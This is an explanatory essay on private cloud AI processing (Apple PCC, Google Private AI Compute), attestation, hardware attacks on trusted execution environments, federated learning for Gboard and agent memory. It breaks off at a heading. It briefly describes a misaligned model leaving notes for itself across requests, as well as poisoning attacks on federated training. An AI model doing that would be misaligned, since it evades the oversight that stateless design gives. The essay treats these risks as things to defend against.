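When Siri Recap sends a condensed conversation to Apple's servers, the wearer cannot see what happens to it. The servers are part of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI tasks too large for a phone. Apple designed PCC for stateless processing, meaning it keeps nothing from a request after handling it, and lets outsiders inspect PCC's software. Google launched a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

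Ordinary end-to-end encryption would not work here, because the model has to read the request to answer it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts its overhead at up to 10,000 times. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls Apple's design exceptional but notes that the server still needs unencrypted data. Apple therefore had to limit what the server can do with the requests it reads.

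### Following one request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a phone sends a request to Apple's servers. The request contains the prompt, the name of the desired model and some settings. The phone attaches a single-use credential to show that the request is legitimate. Apple signs each credential in a scrambled form, so it cannot recognise the credential when it comes back or tell which customer is using it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.

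A load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, then offers the phone a small group of them. It receives nothing that identifies the user, so it cannot direct a particular person's request to a chosen server. The phone checks that the servers are genuine and encrypts the request so that only they, and not the load balancer, have the keys to open it.

One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a server and inspect it. The server also has no general-purpose log, and only measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave it. The server encrypts its disk with a new random key each time it starts, so any data a bug leaves on the disk becomes unreadable at the next restart.

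Apple therefore has no archive that its staff could browse or a court could order it to preserve. If a court ordered Apple to start recording, as one ordered TorrentSpy to do, Apple would have to change the server software, and outsiders could notice the change.

Stateless processing also limits a misaligned model, because the model would start each request with only what it learned in training and what the phone sent. It could still do harm within a single request. It could also leave a note for itself in an answer and receive that note again if the phone included the answer in a later request.

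### How the phone checks the server

Many cloud services rely on a trusted execution environment inside an otherwise ordinary server. The processor isolates this environment by encrypting its memory and controlling access to it. On Apple's own hardware, the protection covers the whole server.

The phone needs to know what software the server is running, and it learns this from a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given one. As a server starts, it hashes each component before running it, a step called measurement. Many systems combine the results into one running value,

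*m*ₖ = H(*m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ₖ)),

where *c*ₖ is the component that loads at step *k*, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings together. If anyone alters a component or loads them in a different order, the final value changes.

In remote attestation, the server's security hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the server's public encryption key. The manufacturer has certified the signing key, so the phone can tell that the statement came from genuine hardware. The statement has to include the encryption key, because an impostor could otherwise show the phone a real server's measurement and supply a key of its own.

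A measurement is useful only if somebody can find out what the measured software does. Apple puts the measurement of every production release in a transparency log, a public list that it can add entries to but cannot remove them from without being detected. Such logs commonly arrange their entries in a tree of hashes whose top hash depends on every entry. To confirm that a log of *n* entries contains a given entry, a phone needs only about log₂ *n* other hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

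The phone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements appear in the log. To run server software that copied requests, Apple would have to list it in the public log, or phones would not send it requests. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it or when an update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A bad release could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, but they would then have lasting evidence of what Apple had done.

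Researchers can run the published software on a Mac that simulates a Private Cloud Compute server, and Apple pays up to $1 million to those who report the most serious flaws. But Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers must check much of the software by reverse-engineering compiled programs.

### Google's system and its audit

Google first used its system for suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of voice recordings in more languages, according to *Private AI Compute*. A request passes from the phone through servers with AMD's trusted execution environments to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The answer goes through a safety filter on its way back.

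Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system in 2025, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it. The firm's report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 findings, with three rated medium risk and none higher. One of the medium-risk findings was that if only one phone signed in shortly before a request arrived, someone who could see both events could work out whose request it was. Google replied that the system has enough users to hide such patterns.

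Unlike in Apple's design, the phone in the version that NCC Group examined relied on Google to check Google's servers. The phone trusted a Google public key, and one Google service held the matching private key. That service used the key for a server only after another Google service, Borg Prime, had checked the server's attestation. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gave strong protection against rogue employees, but that user data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

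They considered this unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware can always build in a way to extract data. The same argument applies to Apple, which designs its own chips. But if Apple changes the software on its servers, the public log will contain evidence of it. In 2025 Google could have made Borg Prime approve a modified server, and outsiders would probably have had no way to tell.

Google published hashes of its server programs. Its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) calls this a first step and says Google plans to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence later. With only a hash, outsiders can tell that a program has changed but not what the new version does. Only Google and the auditors it gave internal access could check the programs themselves.

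Even those auditors had to take some things on trust. To confirm that a crashing program did not save its memory to a file, they watched over a shared screen as Google staff crashed it. They could not confirm Google's statement that only three programs handle users' raw data. The audit also excluded AMD's trusted execution environment, on which much of the system's protection depends.

Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026). These changes would remove much of the difference between Google's design and Apple's, provided that outsiders can examine the programs as well as their hashes.

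In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA's AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps control of the PCC software and will publish all of it for inspection, as it does for its own servers. Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the software underneath PCC, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Apple phased in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

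### What attestation does not prove

A valid attestation is evidence that genuine hardware was running software with a particular hash, but that software may still have flaws. Anderson and colleagues found one in the open-source library that Google uses to check attestations. One of the library's functions reported success when it had no successful attestation to examine. The function should not encounter this case in normal operation, but another bug could cause it, and a server running the faulty code would still have had the hash that Google expected. The auditors were also unsure whether the log covered all the settings files that affect security.

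Attestation also cannot show what happened to the data before it reached the server. The phone holds the text in readable form before encrypting it, so malicious software on the phone could copy it. Apple could also issue a phone update that sent a second copy somewhere else or skipped the check against the log. Researchers can inspect iPhone software and might catch such an update.

Encrypted traffic can reveal some information too. Google's system did not pad messages to a standard size, so an observer could tell how long a request and its answer were. The relay companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, know which internet address sent each request but cannot read the request. If one of them and Google combined their records, they could connect a person to a prompt. Anderson and colleagues thought this was most likely to happen through legal means such as a court order.

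### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation also assumes that nobody can extract the secrets stored in the hardware. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that could extract them, given physical access to a server.

Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and British universities, used a device costing about $50. The attacker needed physical access to the inside of a server with DDR4 memory, an older type still common in data centres. The attack exposed data that Intel's SGX technology was supposed to protect. On AMD machines it defeated attestation, so a tampered system could pass as an intact one.

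WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also required physical access and equipment costing roughly $1,000 or less. It extracted the secret key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations. Some of the same researchers then published TEE.fail, which worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory and recovered secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, including Intel attestation keys. The team showed that someone with such a key could make work on an NVIDIA AI chip appear protected when it was not.

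Stealing an attestation key can do far more damage than stealing one prompt. Until the manufacturer revokes the key, the thief can use it to sign false statements for an unprotected machine. A phone that relied on that signature alone would send its data to the thief.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks like these. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings. But companies often sell confidential computing (processing inside trusted execution environments) as a way to avoid trusting the cloud company, whose technicians have the physical access these attacks require.

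Manufacturers have responded differently to attacks through software. RMPocalypse, published by researchers at ETH Zurich in October 2025, and StackWarp, published by the German research centre CISPA in January 2026, both affected AMD's SEV-SNP. The attacks required control of the software that runs the host machine, but no physical access, and they broke the guarantee that the host cannot interfere with a protected program. AMD released fixes for both. Google's Private AI Compute uses SEV-SNP, the part of the system that NCC Group did not examine. The attacks do not show that anyone could have read Google users' data, since an attacker would first have needed control of Google's host machines.

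Apple planned for physical attackers from the start. Staff take high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it and fitting a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when the server reaches the data centre. Apple also limits what an attacker could gain from one compromised server. If PCC had 10,000 servers and spread requests evenly, an attacker who controlled one would see about one request in 10,000 and could not choose whose.

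Apple keeps a ledger of all the PCC hardware in Google's data centres. For components that could leak data, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to pass a phone's checks. This protects better against a rogue technician than against Google, which owns the buildings and makes one of the security chips.

Physical attacks will matter more as AI chips are installed in other companies' buildings. In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system for confidential AI with AMD processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that some customers will be able to install it in their own data centres, and that Google says the technology lowers the risk of people there reaching sensitive data. Google has not published key details of the system's security.

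Systems run by governments are harder to check. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use, and rated none adequate if a highly capable state runs the system. A state could control the building, the staff and perhaps the hardware supply.

### A memory in the cloud

Google's Private AI Compute used to erase everything when a task ended. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer in September. Pogorelec gives the example of someone who views assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opens them on a laptop. Google presents this as a possible use of the design, not a current feature.

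Each user will have an encrypted database on Google's servers, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When a model needs the memory, a device opens an encrypted channel to a trusted execution environment. The environment decrypts the data, handles the request, saves anything new and encrypts the database again.

Outsiders can still check much of this, including the software that decrypts the memory. A phone can keep the memory locked to any software that is not in the public record. If the system works as Google describes, an employee or thief who copies the stored database gets only encrypted data.

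With persistent memory, a single failure could expose far more than it would in a stateless system. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction *f* of the servers, and the system assigns requests to servers at random. In a stateless system, the attacker sees on average *fn* of a person's *n* requests. If each request opens the person's whole accumulated memory, the chance that the attacker sees that memory at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

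If the attacker controls one server in 1,000 and somebody makes 1,000 requests, the attacker can expect to see one request in the stateless system. With persistent memory, the attacker has a 63% chance of seeing everything the system has remembered up to that point. Google could reduce this risk by decrypting only the entries that a request needs.

Persistent memory may also weaken anonymity. Anderson and colleagues noted that the stateless design prevented Google from telling whether two requests came from the same person. A system with memory has to open the same database each time a person makes a request, so Google can link that person's requests, even without knowing their name, unless the system hides from Google which database each request opens.

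Deletion also becomes harder to check. When a user deletes an entry, the software can remove it from the current database, but an old encrypted copy may survive in a backup. The storage server could supply the old copy in place of the new one, which would bring the deleted entry back. A phone can detect this substitution if it keeps a hash of the latest version, but it cannot determine how many old copies exist.

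Destroying the key would make all copies of the data unreadable, which is what Ring does with old videos. But every device that has the key would have to destroy it, and if one key protects the whole database, the user couldn't delete one entry this way without losing everything. A court could also order Google to preserve the encrypted database and separately order the user to unlock it.

### The cost and who offers it

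Chrapek and colleagues measured how much trusted execution environments slow down language models by running Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, with and without protection. On a single Intel processor, the smallest model generated text about 5–6% more slowly with SGX and 6–11% more slowly with TDX, Intel's newer technology. Part of TDX's slowdown came from running inside a virtual machine, which many cloud customers do anyway. When the model ran across two processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24%, partly because the machine had to encrypt everything that passed between them.

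On NVIDIA's H100 AI chips, the slowdown was 4–8%, and it shrank with larger batches or longer requests. To serve the same number of users despite that slowdown, a provider would need about 4–9% more chips. The largest current models run across many chips, so their overhead could be different. Google claims that protection causes almost no loss of performance on the TPU 8tx.

The larger difficulties may be in engineering and support. Staff cannot look at a failed request to see what went wrong, and they have to record every software release in the public log. Apple also has to inspect its servers much more thoroughly than an ordinary cloud company would.

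Private processing also makes misuse harder to detect. Google's safety filter can check individual answers inside the protected system. But somebody planning an attack could spread harmless-looking questions over many requests, and if the system cannot tell that they came from one person, nobody will see the pattern. Investigators also could not review earlier requests. OpenAI and Anthropic check many customers' traffic for misuse, which gives them a reason to keep it readable to themselves.

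Among the companies with the most capable models, Google had gone furthest with this kind of processing by late 2026. Its Gemini models run in Private AI Compute, and Apple used Gemini technology to build the newest models that run in Private Cloud Compute. Google also rents out machines with confidential AI chips, on which customers can run their own models. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Intel can now check the attestations for one of Google's confidential computing services, so customers need not rely on Google to do it. Meta uses a similar approach for AI features in WhatsApp.

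Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, added confidential processing to a product for businesses in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to release the full software behind the service so independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. Anthropic published research on confidential inference in 2025, and OpenAI said the same year that it planned to let users encrypt their ChatGPT messages. Neither seems to have offered anything comparable to PCC for its main products by late 2026, so their customers mostly depend on contracts and company policy.

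### Proving that data is gone

A provider can sometimes prove that it has erased a particular device. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to do this for small devices such as sensors. Suppose a device can store exactly *M* bits. An inspector sends it *M* random bits and asks for them back. If the device has kept *k* bits of old data, it has no room for *k* of the random ones and must guess them, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Even if it has kept only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, its chance of passing is about one in 10³⁰.

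The proof works only if the inspector knows how much the device can store and can stop it from sending data to another machine. Neither condition is realistic in a data centre, where servers are connected to vast amounts of storage, so an inspector who finds one disk empty learns nothing about the others.

Quantum encryption can partly solve the problem of proving that data has been deleted, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed in 2020 that a person holding a quantum-encrypted message could prove they had deleted it and could no longer read it, even if they later got the key. But the proof only covers a message that the holder hasn't yet decrypted. An AI server has to decrypt a request to answer it, and could then keep an ordinary copy of the text.

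PCC therefore aims to prevent copying. Outsiders can examine the software for ways a request could leave the server, and before the phone sends anything, it can confirm that the server is running that software. These checks are better evidence than a promise to delete, but they depend on outsiders finding every flaw and on the hardware being sound. They also cover only PCC, so they cannot rule out a copy made on the phone or in another service that handled the same text.

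Later inspection cannot fill these gaps. Investigators recovered pictures from Nancy Guthrie's doorbell, which proved that a copy had survived. If they had searched Google's systems and found nothing, they still could not have proved that every copy was gone.

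## Training Gboard without collecting what people type

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, handles almost everything its users type, including messages, searches and passwords. Its suggestions improve when Google trains them on real typing, because people text their friends in a style rarely found on web pages. But an archive of that typing on Google's servers would be at least as sensitive as OpenAI's chat logs, and here too a thief could steal it or a court could order the company to hand it over. Google instead uses federated learning, which trains one shared model from updates computed on many phones. Google built a proof of concept in 2017, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), and Gboard has become the best-documented system of its kind.

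### One round of training

The basic method, federated averaging, comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, which they presented at a conference in 2017. Google's server holds the current model, and each round of training has five steps:

1. The server chooses some phones from those that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi.
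2. It sends each of them the current model.
3. Each phone trains its copy on text stored on the phone. The model predicts the next word, and the phone adjusts the model's parameters so that the word the user really typed becomes a little more likely.
4. Each phone sends back its changed parameters, or only the differences, without the text.
5. The server averages the results into a new shared model.

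A phone with more training examples counts for more in the average:

*w*′ = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the model that phone *k* returns, *n*ₖ is the number of examples it trained on, *n* is the total for all phones in the round, and *w*′ is the new shared model. Suppose one phone trained on 300 examples and moved a parameter to 0.5, while another trained on 100 and moved it to 0.1. The new value is ¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.4.

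Every phone begins a round with the same copy of the network, because the starting values affect how well averaging works. McMahan and colleagues found that the average of two networks did better than either network alone when both had started from the same values, but the result was bad when they had started from different random values. Letting each phone take many training steps before the server averages the networks reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters because phones have slow connections and are often unavailable.

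### What an update reveals

McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that an update from some simple models reveals exactly which words the user typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed something similar for Gboard's real model, which they extracted from the app.

The model had a dictionary of 9,502 words and gave each one a probability of coming next. Its last layer contained one number for each word, called a bias, which makes that word more or less likely in general. Training changes each bias according to a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if the bias rose slightly. If the model gave word *k* a probability of *p*ₖ, the gradient for its bias is

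*p*ₖ − 1 if the user typed word *k*, and *p*ₖ if the user typed something else.

The gradient of the loss is always negative for the typed word's bias and positive for every other word's, so one training step raises the bias of the typed word and lowers all the others. Over a longer text the steps add up, but the typed words usually still stand out, because a trained model gives most other words tiny probabilities. An attacker can find them by comparing the biases before and after training. When Suliman and Leith trained the model on the sentence "learning online is not so private", the biases of those six words moved in the opposite direction from all the others.

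They then used the updated model to put the words in order. Starting from each recovered word, they repeatedly chose the most likely next word from the recovered set, and kept the sentences that training had made much more probable. They tested this on collections of 16 to 256 short text messages and often reconstructed them closely. Adding random noise on the phone gave little protection unless there was enough to make the model much less useful.

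Suliman and Leith tested the attack on updates they simulated from a public collection of text messages, and did not intercept any from real phones. The attacker needs one person's update on its own, which Google's server could see at the time but an ordinary outsider could not. Any word missing from the dictionary comes out as a blank, which hides unusual names, but many secrets contain only common words.

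Larger language models are vulnerable too. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that early attacks on text borrowed methods designed for images and depended heavily on a lucky first guess. Later attacks used a second language model to favour plausible sentences. *SOMP* (2026) reports that the DAGER method can recover entire batches of text exactly from the updates of transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. Noise or compression may defeat a particular attack, but *TIGER* (2026) warns that a failed attack can lead people to underestimate the risk, because a better one may still succeed.

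### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the average of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to give it only their total. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

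Suppose phones A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on the mask 7, A and C on 2, and B and C on 6.

| Phone | Own number | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 7 + 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | − 7 + 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | − 2 − 6 | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server can compute the total, 12, but not the number each phone held. (A also sends 12, but only by coincidence.) In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the masks are spread evenly over the whole range, so a masked number on its own looks random. Each phone masks every parameter in its update this way.

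Sending millions of masks between phones would take too long, so each pair agrees on a short secret and both phones expand it into the same long list of random numbers. Phones that drop out halfway through are a harder problem, because their masks no longer cancel. To handle this, each phone splits its secret key into pieces and gives one to every other phone before sending its masked update. If a phone drops out, the server can rebuild its key once enough of the others send in their pieces, and then remove the leftover masks.

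That creates a risk if the phone was only slow, because its masked update may arrive after the server has learned how to unmask it. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore added a second mask, which each phone chooses alone and also splits into pieces. For any given phone, the other phones help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

Dropouts also slow the server down. In the 2017 prototype, with 500 phones each sending 100,000 numbers, the server needed about two seconds of computing when every phone finished and 62 seconds when 10% dropped out. With 6,500 phones, a typical number for Gboard, there are about 21 million pairs of phones. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version, SecAgg+, in which each phone shares masks with only a few others.

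Secure aggregation protects users from a curious employee or a thief who copies what the server receives, but it protects them less well from a server that breaks the protocol. Such a server could fake all but one of the phones in a round, then subtract the fake updates from the total to get the real person's update. To prevent this, phones need a trustworthy directory of one another's keys. Suliman and Leith object that Google would in practice run the directory as well as the server.

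The combined update can also reveal what people typed. If only one person in a round types a particular phrase, the update still contains its effect, although the server can't tell whose phrase it was. Every participant receives the model before and after a round, and so can work out the combined update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that uses combined updates to recover other participants' text when several organisations fine-tune a language model together. Thousands of phones training a small model should be a much harder target, but secure aggregation alone does not guarantee that.

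### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. The computation has to include some randomness, so that the same data can produce different results. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

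The small number δ allows for rare results that break the main bound. Leaving δ aside, seeing the result can change the odds of any guess about one person by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 3,000 when ε is 8. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 1% chance that you typed a certain sentence. Seeing the finished model can raise that to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, or 97% if ε is 8. These limits cover any possible attack, and a real attacker would probably learn much less.

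Each phone shrinks its Gboard update if the update's overall size exceeds a cap. The server then adds random noise with a standard deviation of seven times the cap, and it counts all phones equally instead of weighting them by their number of examples. The noise is much larger than anything one phone can contribute, but a pattern that thousands of phones share can still be detected.

Using more phones in each training round allows more privacy at the same accuracy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise setting of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a noise setting of 7. Both the number of phones and the noise grew about thirteenfold, and the models were about equally accurate, but the larger noise hides each person far better.

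Each time a phone takes part, it reveals a little more, so a timer prevents it from returning for one to six days. This works badly for languages with few users. If a million phones are available and each round needs 6,500, the server uses them all in about 153 rounds and must then start reusing them. In 3,000 rounds, each phone would take part about 20 times.

### What Google published in 2023

Xu and colleagues reported more than twenty small Gboard models trained with differential privacy, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters each. Google mostly measures their privacy in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a related scale on which a smaller ρ also means more privacy. The results below come from live tests comparing models that predict the next word with the models Gboard was using before.

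| Language | Estimated phones | ρ | Change in accuracy | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 1.86 | +7.8% | Simple word statistics |
| German (Germany) | 3.24 million | 0.48 | +12.5% | Simple word statistics |
| English (India) | 7.72 million | 1.14 | +0.4% | Neural network without differential privacy |
| English (US) | 13 million | 1.31 | +0.1% | Neural network without differential privacy |
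| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 0.45 | +0.3% | Neural network without differential privacy |

The large gains in Europe came mostly from replacing an older kind of model. The last three rows are a better test of the effect of privacy, and they show no loss of accuracy, although American users picked the new model's suggestions slightly less often. Google had first trained the new models on public web pages, an advantage that may have helped offset the noise.

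With δ at one in ten billion, ε ranged from 4.49 to 13.69 across the launched models. The most private was a second US English model, with a factor e^ε of about 90. The Portugal model, which had the fewest phones, was the least private, with a factor of about 880,000. In theory, a factor that large could let an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million guess become nearly 50% sure of it. The training probably still hides a great deal in practice, but the mathematical guarantee alone is weak.

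The guarantee also had limits. It applied to each phone rather than each person, so somebody with two phones had less protection. It did not count the small loss of privacy from trying different training settings. Most importantly, it depended on Google's server adding the noise correctly, which nobody outside Google could check. Only two of the models used secure aggregation, because it made training notably slower. With the others, Google's server could have read each phone's update, and users had to trust Google to combine the updates without keeping them.

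*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every production Gboard language model that Google had trained on users' data used federated learning with differential privacy. Users can opt out of contributing by turning off a setting called "Improve for everyone", which may be on by default, according to InternetUA's *Чи бачить клавіатура все, що ви вводите* (2026).

### Finding new words

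A keyboard also has to learn new words, such as "Wordle", without learning anybody's password. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a method in which phones vote on one letter at a time. If earlier votes showed that "CO" was a common beginning, a phone whose user had typed "COVID-19" could vote for "COV". Each phone added noise to its vote before sending it, so users did not have to trust the server to add it. This approach, called local differential privacy, needs far more noise overall because each phone must add enough to hide its own vote, whereas a trusted server could add noise once to the combined total. Each letter position needed about 500,000 users, and the words the method found accounted for only about 17% of the typed words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary in English and Indonesian.

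In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) announced a replacement that uses trusted execution environments, the isolated processors behind Private AI Compute. Phones encrypt unfamiliar words and upload them with a list of the programs that may process them. A key service, also running in trusted hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. The approved program counts the words, adds noise to the counts and releases only the words that pass a threshold. The key service also prevents repeated runs of the same analysis, which would let someone average out the noise.

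This system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The old method guaranteed only an ε of 10 per phone per day against a server that inspected individual votes, which means a phone's data could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 22,000. The new method guarantees an ε of ln 3 per phone per week, which limits that factor to three, as long as the hardware and software work as intended.

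### The text leaves the phone

Google then applied the same idea to training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones no longer compute updates but upload encrypted training data, and all training runs in trusted hardware on Google's servers. As with Private Cloud Compute, a phone checks a public log before sending anything. In this case it checks for the exact program that will use its data, so outsiders can see how that program adds the noise.

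The first benefit is that more phones take part. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed in 38 days, and phones that were available more often were more likely to be chosen. With the new system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data in about six days, and the training used all of them equally.

Having all the data in advance also lets the program space out each phone's turns as widely as possible. In 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, the maximum number of times any phone took part fell from eight to three, so the system needed less noise for the same privacy guarantee. Google tested the resulting models on groups of 3.5 million phones each. The best new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one it would replace. People typed about as fast and corrected about as many words with both models. Training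 took three weeks instead of two months.

A standard formula converts these figures to the more familiar scale:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With δ again at one in ten billion, ε falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7. The largest possible change in the odds therefore falls from a factor of about 4,000 to about 100.

However, the new design no longer keeps the raw text on the phone, the feature that first made federated learning attractive. In 2024, Google adopted a broader definition of federated learning, based on who controls the data and what others can do with it rather than on where the computing happens. According to InternetUA, Google's position in July 2026 was that Gboard does not send ordinary typed text to its servers. Phones in the new system do send training text, although Google should be unable to read it.

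Anyone who defeats the trusted hardware can now get the text itself. The system runs on the AMD and Intel technologies that researchers broke in 2025 and 2026. The earlier approach also put text at risk, because an individual update can reveal much of it, and for most of the 2023 models the server received those updates unprotected. In the new system, the keys expire, after which nobody can decrypt the uploads. If the keys last 30 days and Google spends six of them collecting data, it has 24 left to finish training. Daly and colleagues describe this expiry as "best-effort", so it is weaker evidence of deletion than the public log is of the permitted uses.

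Tying the data to a program protects strongly against function creep. Google cannot later search existing uploads for something else, because the key service would not release the keys. It could change the program only for future uploads, and the change would be public. Under the old system, owners could with a lot of effort inspect the software on their phones, but they couldn't see what the server did with the results.

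### Larger language models

By September 2026 Google had used the new system only for models of up to 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need trusted hardware with AI chips and faster communication between machines.

In the meantime, Google uses an indirect method. Xu and Zhang explain that it asks large models, which have not seen users' typing, to invent realistic phone conversations. Small models pre-trained on this synthetic text predicted the next word 22.8% better, in relative terms, than ones pre-trained on ordinary web pages. For Gboard's proofreading feature, which uses a large model, Google also trains small models on users' phones with differential privacy. It uses the small models' scores to help judge which invented examples most resemble real typing, and gives those examples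 more weight when fine-tuning the large model. Nobody's messages enter the large model's training data, but Google still found private training on real typing critical for the small models it launches.

Hospitals and banks have also used federated learning to train shared models on medical records and payment data. This is very useful to them because the law or competition may prevent them from pooling their records. But with ten hospitals rather than 6,500 participants, each one's contribution is harder to disguise without ruining the model.

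### A limit on data, with little effect on what the model can do

Federated learning with these protections prevents much of the misuse in the earlier cases, because Google holds no readable archive of what people type. Differential privacy also limits what the finished model can reveal about any one person, so someone who steals it should learn little about individual users, and a misaligned model should have little private information to use against them.

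Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person but does almost nothing to limit its other abilities. It deliberately preserves the patterns that many people share, and a model learns most of its skills from those. A government could have phones train a keyboard model to recognise the way dissidents write. Federated learning would keep the raw text on the phones during training, and the privacy loss bound ε could be tiny, but the finished model could still flag dissidents as they typed, including people who had taken no part in the training. Developers could also train a model to write convincing scams or pursue harmful aims without breaking any of the privacy guarantees, so somebody still has to check what the model does.

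It can even make some of that checking harder. In an attack called poisoning, a participant sends a harmful update, for example to make the keyboard suggest a fraudulent website after the name of a bank. A developer who holds all the training data can search it for such material, but with secure aggregation the server sees only the total of all the updates and cannot tell which phone sent what. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that this lets an attacker submit any parameters, and that simple tests of the resulting model may not expose the attack.

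The cap on each update's size should limit the damage, but the phone applies the cap, and an attacker can modify the phone's software. In an average over 6,500 phones, an update 6,500 times the normal size would count for about as much as all the others combined. The server would probably notice such a distorted result. Bonawitz and colleagues were more worried about subtler cheating, such as a phone doubling its real values. Phones could in principle prove that their updates were within the limit without revealing the updates, but in 2017 even one such proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol.

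Google's newest design removes part of this problem. The servers now compute the updates and can apply the cap themselves, so a malicious phone can no longer send an arbitrary update. It can still send misleading text, though an attacker would need many phones to have much effect. Nobody at Google can read the uploads to look for a coordinated attack, so any search for one has to be part of the published program, which attackers can also study.

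## Persistent memory in AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Many agents now have persistent memory, meaning they can save records during one task and read them in later ones. Limits on doorbell clips, plate records and chat logs mainly protect people from other people. A limit on an agent's memory also restricts the agent itself, which makes it a better test of whether forgetting can reduce harm from misalignment.

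### How an agent stores and finds a memory

A language model's general knowledge is in its parameters, or weights. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, and every user gets the same ones. The model also reads a context, which is the text of the current task, including instructions, messages and tool results. When the task ends, the context is gone, and the next task starts with nothing from it unless the agent, or a program around it, has saved something.

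The saved record may be a word-for-word copy of an exchange or a summary of it. Many designs turn each record into a vector, so that records with similar meanings have similar vectors. When a new task arrives, the program turns it into a vector too, finds the closest records and pastes them into the context, where the model reads them like any other text. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, reads and writes text files without this search.

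Some designs favour recent records. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, simulated a town of 25 characters and chose which memories to put in a character's context by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

A language model rated the importance of each memory, and relevance was the similarity between vectors. Recency was 0.995ʰ, where *h* was the number of simulated hours since the character last retrieved the memory. The program rescaled all three numbers to between 0 and 1, then added them. Before rescaling, recency fell to 0.43 after a week without retrieval and 0.03 after 30 days. But the program never deleted the memory, so a sufficiently relevant question could still bring it back.

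### DeChant's argument

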